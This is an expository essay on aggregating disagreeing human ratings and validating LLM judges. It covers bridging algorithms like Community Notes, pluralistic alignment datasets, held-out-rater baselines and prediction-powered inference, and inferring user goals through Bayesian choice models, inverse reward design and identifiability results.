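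A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term $\mu$ is a baseline, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If the viewpoints have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. What remains is $i_n$, the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint, and the system uses it as the note's score. Nobody tells the model about politics, because it estimates all these numbers from the ratings by minimising

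$$\sum_{r_{un}}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(\mu^2+i_u^2+i_n^2)+0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint whenever it can.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to a camp with $f_u=1$ and 20% to a camp with $f_u=-1$. Note P seems helpful to 90% of the larger camp but only 10% of the smaller one, while note Q seems helpful to 60% of each. P wins a simple vote, with 74% to Q's 60%. If we ignore the penalties, the baseline and raters' generosity, the model for P has to satisfy $i_n+f_n=0.9$ and $i_n-f_n=0.1$, which gives $i_n=0.5$ and $f_n=0.4$. For Q, $i_n=0.6$ and $f_n=0$, so Q has the higher score regardless of the size of each camp.

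Twitter's own researchers tested the idea in surveys of its users. In one, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In a larger survey that tested only the algorithm, the reduction was 26%.

The cost is that most notes never appear. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several other checks. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works like adding nine empty ratings to every note:

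$$i_n\approx\bar r\,\frac{k}{k+9}$$

Here $k$ is the number of ratings and $\bar r$ is the average amount by which they exceed what the other terms predict. A note with $\bar r=0.6$ needs 18 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40, and one with $\bar r=0.5$ needs 36. A mildly favourable rating can push a note back below the threshold.

The system can also treat minority views as error. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the final calculation excludes raters unless at least 66% of their early ratings match the notes' provisional labels. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this removed about half of all raters. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the official model still uses a single number for viewpoint, so it can place people in only two camps. If people rating emails disagreed about length and, independently, about bullets, one number could not represent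 both disagreements.

Requiring raters to agree makes most sense when everyone has to see the same thing, such as a note under a public post. For the grieving user, it would favour a reply that neither devout nor secular people mind, even if each group would be better served by a different reply.

### Serving groups differently

Suppose half of users value only a religious reply and half value only a secular one. Giving everyone the same reply satisfies only half of them, but matching the reply to the user's group can satisfy everyone. Brodkey and colleagues use a similar example to argue for one model that adapts to the user's group. Their method gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when groups overlap. In the coffee experiment, it reduced the highest distortion in any group from 1.28 to 1.08. The method requires data on which groups each user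 belongs to, and it can't improve on a single reply for everyone if those groups are unrelated to what people want.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used language models to turn people's answers to an international values survey into pairs of chatbot replies, one that matched the person's answers and one that didn't. The dataset has about 500,000 pairs based on 2,000 people in 20 countries. On a separate measure of culture, the trained models came closer to each country's profile than the alternatives did, with an error up to 27.7% lower.

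People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged these models' replies to be more typical of their country's values. But the researchers chose the prompts on which the models differed most, and asked people which reply was more typical of their country, not which one they wanted. A model trained to sound typically Brazilian could still give many Brazilians replies they don't want.

### Giving raters a real choice

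None of these methods can detect a difference between raters if the options don't let them express it. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the survey of 15,000 people in five countries, also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English replies nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Four replies sampled from one model usually included none that expressed traditional values, so a devout rater would have had nothing suitable to choose.

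To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They then used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people made 233,319 choices, each between four replies. The participants came from the same five countries as the survey, and 66% of the comparisons were in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 choices, and participants explained 44% of all choices in writing.

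At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same replies. Because each person made dozens of choices, researchers can also check whether someone who picks a religious reply once does so consistently.

### When one standard should apply

Some disagreements between groups of raters shouldn't lead a model to give each group a different answer. If a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give before a visit, the answer depends on the law where the tenant lives, and a model that told each group what most of its members believed would mislead some of them. Safety rules often protect people who aren't part of the conversation, so a group's approval of a dangerous answer is a weak reason to give it.

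A single written standard is also easier to check. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the company's published rules for its models' behaviour as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the rules, and changed some of the rules in response to the disagreements. This is the company's own account, and broad agreement on principles doesn't mean that people want the same replies. Nearly everyone might accept "be kind to a grieving user" and still disagree about whether to mention faith.

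The case for preserving differences between raters is strongest for tone, length, format and personal values, where giving one user a different reply does not harm other users. A single standard can accommodate these differences by telling the model to follow each user's wishes in these areas while keeping facts and safety limits the same for everyone.

The choice of standard also determines which raters are wrong. If the written rules require a shortened email to keep every deadline, the seventy raters who looked only at length were wrong and the other thirty were right. Dawid–Skene would still treat the seventy raters' labels as correct, because the ratings are the same under either standard. To prevent this, the evaluator has to include some drafts whose correct labels come from the rules, and score the raters against those.

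## Checking an automated judge against people who disagree

An LLM judge can rate ten thousand shortened emails at little cost. Before relying on one, an evaluator usually has people rate a sample, takes the median or mean of their scores for each email, and measures how closely the judge matches it. The evaluator then needs a human benchmark to interpret the result. Using the raters' agreement with one another as that benchmark is the obvious choice, but it makes the judge look too good.

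An automated judge can agree more closely with the raters' average than the raters agree with each other, because averaging removes much of their individual error. Suppose six raters score every email, their errors are independent, and any two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.40. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the six has a reliability of 0.80. A seventh person from the same pool would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.40\times0.80}=0.57$ with that average, and would seem to outperform the six, whose correlation with each other is 0.40. A judge with a correlation of 0.50 with the average would also seem to outperform them, although it tracks quality less well than any of them does.

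*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) compares human raters with an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, that scores how AI models behave under pressure. Over 50 conversations, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the mean of five raters, while the raters' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73. If we treat 0.73 as the correlation between two raters, one rater's correlation with the mean of the other four would be about 0.82. The judge therefore agreed with the raters about as well as one more person would, which is useful but less impressive than comparing 0.84 with 0.73 suggests.

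### Holding out each rater in turn

A fair comparison scores people in the same way as the judge:

1. Have at least four people score each item. With only three, each person faces the median of two others, which is not much steadier than a single score.
2. Set one rater aside and take the median of the others' scores for each item.
3. Pair the absent rater's scores with those medians. Do the same for every rater, and compute one agreement coefficient over all the pairs. This is the human baseline.
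4. Compute the same coefficient for the judge, ideally against the same medians.
5. Resample the items many times to get a confidence interval for the gap between the judge and the baseline.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applies this method to three software datasets. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code. In another, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. For each dataset, the researchers used the judge that the original study had found best, which was GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

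| Criterion | Raters with one another | Held-out rater | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: adequacy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: adequacy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
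| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The held-out rater beats the judge on all nine rows, although the usual comparison would have put the judge ahead of people on the last two. When the researchers compared the judge with one rater at a time, without using a median, people again led on every row, and only the readability gap was small enough to be due to chance.

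### Why judges seem to win on disputed items

The overall figures combine clear items with disputed ones. On the 85 commit messages whose explanation of "why" got the same score from all six raters, GPT-4's agreement with them was only 0.58. On the 200 most disputed messages, GPT-4 reached 0.63 and a held-out rater scored 0.57, a gap that could be chance. The raters' agreement with one another on those messages was 0.40, and comparing GPT-4 with that figure instead would exaggerate its lead.

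Selecting items by disagreement creates another bias. Some items enter the disputed group only because a rater slipped, and that slip lowers human agreement within the group. The judge's slips don't affect which items enter the group, so the judge has an advantage even over a held-out rater.

The researchers checked for this by putting a person in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had led the held-out raters by 0.43 on adequacy for both Java and Python. The researchers then counted a summary as disputed when two raters disagreed about it, and scored the third rater as if that person were the judge. The third rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. An ordinary person therefore showed the same apparently "superhuman" ability, by a larger margin than GPT-4-turbo.

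With six raters, an evaluator can avoid the problem by using the ratings from three to identify disputed items and the ratings from the other three for the comparison. When the researchers did this in all 20 possible ways, GPT-4's average lead on disputed explanations was 0.03.

### Newer judges

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several LLM agents. None beat the original judges on more than four of the nine rows. On explaining why code had changed, the three newer models scored 0.60 to 0.64, compared with GPT-4's 0.75. The multi-agent methods did best on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46 against the held-out rater's 0.40, but they did not consistently improve results elsewhere. This is unsurprising because LLM judges often make the same mistakes.

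This comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original studies had chosen them as the best of several on the same data and the newer models used the older ones' prompts. A low score also doesn't prove that a model judges badly. GPT-5.5's agreement with raters on the conciseness of Java summaries was −0.01, perhaps because it applies a different definition of conciseness.

For evaluators who need a single number, the paper proposes *human-ceiling agreement*, which is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to one another. It gives most weight to items on which people agree. If three raters give a draft 5, 5 and 5, a random scorer that picks uniformly from 1 to 5 is off by 2 points on average, so the draft counts heavily. If they give it 1, 3 and 5, their scores are further from one another on average than from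 a random scorer's, so the draft doesn't count at all. A score above 1 means only that the judge is closer to the raters than they are to one another.

### Deciding whether a judge can replace a rater

The human baseline doesn't tell an evaluator how small the gap must be before the judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no answer. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

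1. Leave out one rater. For each item, check whether the judge or the absent rater is closer to the other raters. The closer one gets a point, and both get a point if they tie.
2. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge got a point and $\rho^h$ the share on which the rater did. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
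3. Repeat this for each rater, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 drafts the judge is closer on 20, the absent rater is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.75 and $\rho^h$ is 0.80. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the p-value is about 0.01, and the judge would win if the results for the other raters were similar. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the judge loses. A judge can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than the people it replaces, so anyone who reports a pass should also report $\varepsilon$.

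The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on the full set of expert comparisons of chatbot conversations. Within the dataset of skin lesion images, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

Judges are more likely to fail when raters disagree strongly, because it is then hard to tell whether the judge or a given rater is closer to the other raters. A failure may mean that the instructions are unclear or that the question is a matter of taste. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when raters assign labels, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score, even though it would never represent the 30 raters in 100 who care about deadlines. For subjective tasks, the paper suggests a modified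 version of the test that accounts for minority opinions.

In many projects, different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such projects. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough, and LLMs passed in about half of the real-world setups.

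### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Even a judge that fails these tests can save work if the evaluator only needs an average. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the judge's ratings of a large set of items and corrects them with people's ratings of a small one:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{large}} - \bar g_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is people's average rating of the small set, and $\bar g_{\text{small}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{large}}$ are the judge's average ratings of the small and large sets. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the evaluator relies on the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased.

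Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 shortened emails. People check another 200, chosen at random, and approve 140 of them (70%). The judge approves 158 of the 200 (79%), so it is too generous by nine percentage points. With $\lambda=1$, the corrected approval rate for the assistant is

$$70\% + (80\% - 79\%) = 71\%$$

If the judge and people disagreed on 26 of the 200 emails, the 95% margin of error is 4.9 points. With only the human ratings, the margin would be 6.4 points, and the evaluator would need about 336 ratings to reduce it to 4.9.

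The saving depends on how well the judge's ratings predict people's. If the judge and people had disagreed on 60 emails with the same averages, using $\lambda=1$ would increase the margin to 7.5 points. The best $\lambda$ would be about 0.25, which gives 6.2 points, hardly better than ignoring the judge. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a similarly small gain on real preference data where the LLM's choices were weakly correlated with people's. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, added Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements to 30 human ones, which reduced the standard error of a measure of search quality from 4.45 to 3.50. Reaching that standard error with people alone would have taken about 49 judgements.

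The small set has to represent the large one. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the judge's bias cancels out because its averages for the two sets estimate the same quantity. The averages estimate different quantities if people check only the emails for which the judge's rating was uncertain. Leaderboards that choose each new comparison based on earlier votes also need a special version of the method, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The correction moves the estimate towards what people would have said, so if they overlook missing deadlines, the corrected figure won't account for them either.

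An evaluator who needs a score for each item can combine people's rankings with a model's scores. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) first combine people's comparisons into one ranking, giving more weight to consistent raters. They then change the model's scores as little as possible to fit that ranking. If people rank three drafts from worst to best and the model scores them 55, 70 and 64, the last two scores are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 67.

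The method suits tasks in which raters differ in skill but not in taste, and its theory assumes that the model's errors are independent of the raters'. In the paper's tests, it was more accurate than people or models alone. But it keeps the model's average score, so if the model scores every draft 20 points too high, the final scores will be too.

### Judging research proposals

The TASTE benchmark gives judges the harder task of predicting which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience, and each of the 92 pairs has a label from only one of them.

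The 77% estimate of human performance comes from comparing the labels with scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler. For many pairs, different people scored the two proposals, so a lenient scorer could reverse their order. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

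Models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When the researchers hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs.

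### When the experts may be wrong

The experts in TASTE had about six minutes to rate each proposal and another four to discuss it. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. In the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work. Experiments could settle many of the latter. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out proposed projects, the apparent advantage of the AI-written ideas disappeared.

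Suppose experts pick the better proposal 70% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with them only 70% of the time, so it would rank below another expert who shared some of their mistakes and agreed with them 77% of the time. High agreement shows that a judge can predict what these experts would say, which is useful if the judge is meant to save them time, but the level of agreement doesn't show whether the judge is right.

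Citation counts are a poor substitute for expert labels. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) cites earlier findings that citation counts reflect an author's visibility, the journal's prestige and professional networks more than quality. Experimental results are better evidence than citations. *rTaste* (2026) has AI agents propose small, cheap experiments and measures how accurately the agents predict the outcomes, though an accurate prediction doesn't show that the experiment was worth doing.

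Some of a judge's errors can be found without an expert. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which no view of research quality could justify. An evaluator can also ask for the same rating several times to see whether it changes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 open models for each rating ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time.

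For the email assistant, an evaluator can delete the deadline from 50 good drafts and ask the judge whether each edited draft keeps everything important. If the judge approves many of them, it is unfit for that check, even if it agrees closely with raters who also overlook the missing deadlines.

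## Inferring a goal from choices and ratings

The user who asked for a shorter email to a landlord may want brevity or may want the landlord to act. That user's own choices are better evidence of the goal than a panel's votes. Suppose the assistant offers draft X, which is shorter, and draft Y, which keeps the deadline. A user who picks Y probably cares about the deadline, but may have chosen carelessly or just liked its bullet points.

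### Bayes' rule and the noisy choice model

Bayes' rule turns a choice into probabilities for the possible goals:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{choice})=\frac{P(\text{choice}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g}P(\text{choice}\mid g)\,P(g)}$$

The prior, $P(\text{goal})$, is how likely the goal was before the user chose. The other term, $P(\text{choice}\mid\text{goal})$, requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *noisy choice model*:

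$$P(c\mid U,C)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, and the *utility* $U(c)$ is a number for how much someone with that goal values option $c$. As in the work on distortion by Gölz and colleagues, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most, and with two options the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the user has one of two goals, each equally likely at first, and $\beta$ is 1.

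| Goal | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Make the landlord act | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

If the user picks Y, the probability of the second goal rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.88}{0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.27}=0.77$$

Each choice of this kind multiplies the odds by $0.88/0.27$, or about 3.3. A second choice, on another email about the same repair, therefore raises the odds to 10.7 to 1 and the probability to 0.91. This holds only if the choices are independent given the goal. Showing the user the same two drafts again would not give an independent choice, because the user will probably repeat the first answer.

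Choosing X would be stronger evidence than choosing Y, because someone who wants the landlord to act loses two units by choosing X, while someone who wants brevity loses only one by choosing Y. Choosing X would raise the probability of brevity to 0.86. The prior matters too. If four in five users who ask for a shorter email want only brevity, one choice of Y raises the probability that the user wants the landlord to act from 0.20 to just 0.45.

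The assistant can pick a draft without being certain of the user's goal. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the landlord to act, X has an expected utility of $2(1-p)$ and Y has $1+p$, so Y is better whenever $p$ is above one third. This assumes that a unit of utility means the same under both goals. With an even prior, the assistant should already favour Y, so only a choice of X would change its plan.

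The result depends heavily on $\beta$, as the table shows for a single choice of Y.

| $\beta$ | Chance of Y if the goal is brevity | Chance of Y if the goal is action | Probability of the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

An assistant that overestimates $\beta$ will be too confident after one careless click.

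Language models don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule when they guess what a user wants. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) cites evidence that models without special training often fail to infer hidden preferences. Training on examples of Bayesian reasoning can make a model's recommendations match those of a Bayesian decision maker, but the paper notes that the right recommendation doesn't prove the model applied Bayes' rule, since many beliefs can lead to the same choice. An evaluator can still use Bayes' rule to check whether an assistant changes its guess by a reasonable amount.

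### Ratings, corrections, silence and wording

Users rarely choose between two drafts side by side. More often they click a thumbs-up, ask for a change or say nothing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the noisy choice model also covers these cases. The paper is about robots, but the method works for drafts. The evaluator has to specify which options the person had, even if nobody listed them, and which outcome each option stands for. The formula then applies to the utilities of those outcomes.

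| What the user does | Options the user had | Outcome each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a draft | X or Y | The draft itself |
| Rates a draft | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The draft, or the draft the user expected |
| Asks for a correction | Any correction, or none | The closest draft that includes the correction, or the draft unchanged |
| Says nothing | Object or stay silent | A new draft, or the draft unchanged |
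| Words the request | Any request the user could have made | The drafts that would satisfy it |

A thumbs-up can depend on what the person expected as well as on the output's utility. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. Suppose a user who wants the landlord to act receives draft X, which is worth 0 to them. If they expected a useless draft worth −1, the model gives a 73% chance of a thumbs-up. If they expected something as good as Y, the chance falls to 12%, though the draft and the goal are the same.

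A correction, such as "put the deadline back", is evidence that the user prefers the corrected draft to the original. A user's own edits to the text can serve as similar evidence.

Silence is strong evidence of a user's goal only if the user could easily have objected. Suppose the assistant sends X, and the user can get Y by complaining, which takes one unit of effort. A user who wants brevity would stay silent 88% of the time and one who wants the landlord to act 27% of the time, so silence raises the probability that the user wants brevity to 0.77. If complaining takes three units of effort, both kinds of user usually stay silent, and the probability rises only to 0.57. A user who never noticed the missing deadline would stay silent whatever their goal.

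The wording of a request is a choice among the things the user could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still has obeyed, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. For the email, suppose the user could have asked for a draft that is "shorter", "as short as possible" or "shorter, but with the deadline". The first request fits both X and Y, the second fits only X, and the third fits only Y. If the user values each request by the average utility of the drafts that fit it, the noisy choice model gives these results:

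| Request | Chance if the goal is brevity | Chance if the goal is action | Probability of the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shorter" | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| "As short as possible" | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| "Shorter, but with the deadline" | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The user asked only for a "shorter" email and didn't mention the deadline. This is slight evidence that they don't care about the deadline, but only if it occurred to them that an assistant might remove it.

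Separate pieces of evidence combine by multiplication, again if they are independent given the goal. After the word "shorter" and a choice of Y, the probability of the second goal is 0.72. Each kind of evidence can have its own $\beta$, since a user may choose carefully between drafts but click thumbs-up almost at random. The original email is evidence too, because the user chose to put a deadline in it. Jeon and colleagues make a similar argument about a robot that finds an untouched carpet beside a well-used path. The robot can infer that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

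These calculations depend on an accurate list of options. If the user would have preferred an 80-word draft with the deadline but the assistant offered only X and Y, choosing Y doesn't mean they wanted 120 words. When the options are implicit, the evaluator has to guess what the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the goal.

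### Why a stated objective is also evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a written objective is only evidence of what its author wants, and that its meaning depends on the situations the author had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying on dirt paths and off the grass. She writes an objective that rewards this behaviour and tests it in places with only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her objective doesn't penalise, so a robot that follows the objective literally drives into the lava.

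*Inverse reward design* treats Alice's objective as a noisy choice among the objectives she could have written. She is more likely to write an objective if it leads to behaviour she values in the environment where she expects the robot to work:

$$P(\tilde U\mid U^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(\xi)\mid \tilde U,\tilde M]\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde U$ is the objective she wrote, $U^*$ is what she wants, $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind, and $\xi$ is what the robot does there when it follows $\tilde U$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $U^*$. Since there was no lava in $\tilde M$, Alice would have been equally happy with the written objective whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. The robot should therefore remain unsure about lava. If it also avoids risks when unsure, it will go around the lava.

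Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world, where their robot avoided lava even without a lava detector. In another test, two sensors had always agreed during training but later gave conflicting readings. A robot that followed the written objective literally relied on whichever sensor that objective used, while theirs went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Suppose a company tells its email assistant to use as few words as possible and tests this instruction on chatty messages to friends, which contain no deadlines. Adding "but keep every deadline" would not have changed those drafts, so the company's choice of the shorter instruction is no evidence that it wants to drop deadlines. The choice would be much better evidence if the tests had included emails with deadlines and the company had read the results without changing the instruction.

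The method still needs a list of goals the author might have had. It also needs a policy for doubtful cases, because an assistant that avoids every risk would never delete anything.

### Differences that choices don't reveal

Even unlimited choices can't distinguish a careful user with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. The noisy choice model depends only on the product $\beta U$, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every utility gives the same predictions. This doesn't matter if the assistant only has to pick the draft one user likes better, but it does if a company wants to weigh one user's loss against another's.

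If we already know $\beta$, the user's mistakes become informative. Suppose a user values their worst draft at 0 and their best at 4, and we want to know whether a third, cautious draft is worth 1 or 3. A user who never made mistakes would rank the drafts in the same order either way. With $\beta=1$, the user picks the cautious draft over the worst one 73% of the time if it is worth 1, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3. The difference matters if the alternative is a bold email that is equally likely to turn out as well as the best draft or as badly as the worst. The bold email is worth 2 on average, so it is a better choice than the cautious draft only if the cautious draft is worth 1.

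*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves results of this kind for many types of data, identifying which changes to a person's utilities would leave the data the same even with unlimited observations. One such change is adding the same amount to every option's utility, so comparing two drafts can't show whether either is any good. The data also don't constrain utilities for situations that can never arise in the setting where the data were collected.

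The landlord example has a similar gap. Suppose a third possible goal is to send an email in bullets, with X worth 0 and Y worth 2, the same utilities as for the user who wants the landlord to act. If all three goals are equally likely at first, repeated choices of Y will rule out brevity, but the probabilities of the other two will both approach 0.5. An assistant that had considered only the original two goals would become almost certain that the user wanted the landlord to act.

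People can also make the same choices while valuing the separate results of an action differently. Suppose that a deadline in an email makes the landlord either do the repair or start a quarrel, with equal probability. One tenant values the repair at 4 and the quarrel at 0. Another, who is looking for grounds to leave, values the repair at 1 and the quarrel at 3. Draft Y is worth 2 on average to both, so they make the same choices. If they both move to a building where the landlord responds to deadlines with a repair 90% of the time, Draft Y is worth 3.6 to the first tenant and 1.2 to the second.

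Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data leave this kind of ambiguity, a learned goal can fit perfectly in the setting that produced the data and still be almost arbitrary in any setting where actions have different consequences. The result is this strong only if utility can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. That assumption is reasonable for the landlord email, because people care about outcomes.

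Such ambiguity is harmless when every goal that fits the data leads to the same decision. An assistant choosing only between X and Y for this user doesn't need to know whether the user cares about the deadline or the bullets, since Y is better either way. If the next email has a deadline but is clearly unsuited to bullets, the assistant needs to know which of the two the user cares about.

### Telling goals from mistakes

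The noisy choice model assumes that people tend to choose what they value and that their mistakes are random. The formula gives the same probabilities if $\beta$ is −1 and every utility has the opposite sign. A user who picks Y may be choosing well and want the landlord to act, or may be choosing badly and want the landlord to do nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a goal combined with a *planner*, the process, with all its biases, that turns goals into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and these are compatible with any goal, because a planner could produce them whatever the goal is. Even knowing what the person would do in every possible situation would not be enough to identify the goal.

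A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together. They then give some absurd explanations that are very short once we have a description of the behaviour:

- The person has no goal and just behaves this way.
- The person's only goal is to behave in exactly this way, and they succeed.
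- The person's only goal is to avoid behaving this way, and they always fail.

They also argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so a sensible explanation would include information that isn't in the behaviour.

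This last part of the argument is the weakest, and the paper offers it only as a conjecture. An explanation can be long and still be the shortest one available. If human behaviour results from wants, beliefs and limited attention, describing those may be the most compact way to describe the behaviour. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, but few physicists would give up on simple laws because of it. An absurd explanation built from the data in that case would be "the universe starts empty, and the law is that all these events happen".

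But the comparison with physics doesn't solve the problem of the reversed goal. An explanation that reverses both the goal and the planner is barely longer than the sensible one, so simplicity is at most a slight reason to choose the sensible one. Physicists can ignore such a near-tie when both explanations predict the same events, but an assistant acts on the goal it infers, and pursuing the opposite of what someone wants is the worst thing it could do.

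Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable choice. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. I think the theorem is correct but less alarming in practice than it sounds, because we can safely assume that users mostly pick drafts they like, which rules out the reversed goals.

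Ordinary, systematic mistakes are a bigger practical problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student's mistakes are random can't tell that the student underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. In the landlord email example, a user may want a quick repair but wrongly believe that landlords ignore anything over 100 words. This user will keep choosing X, and the assistant will become more and more confident that the user wants only brevity.

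Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the observer knows the goal in some of the tasks. In tests with simulated people on a navigation task, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network used to approximate the planner was inexact, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. They recommend combining data with known facts about human biases.

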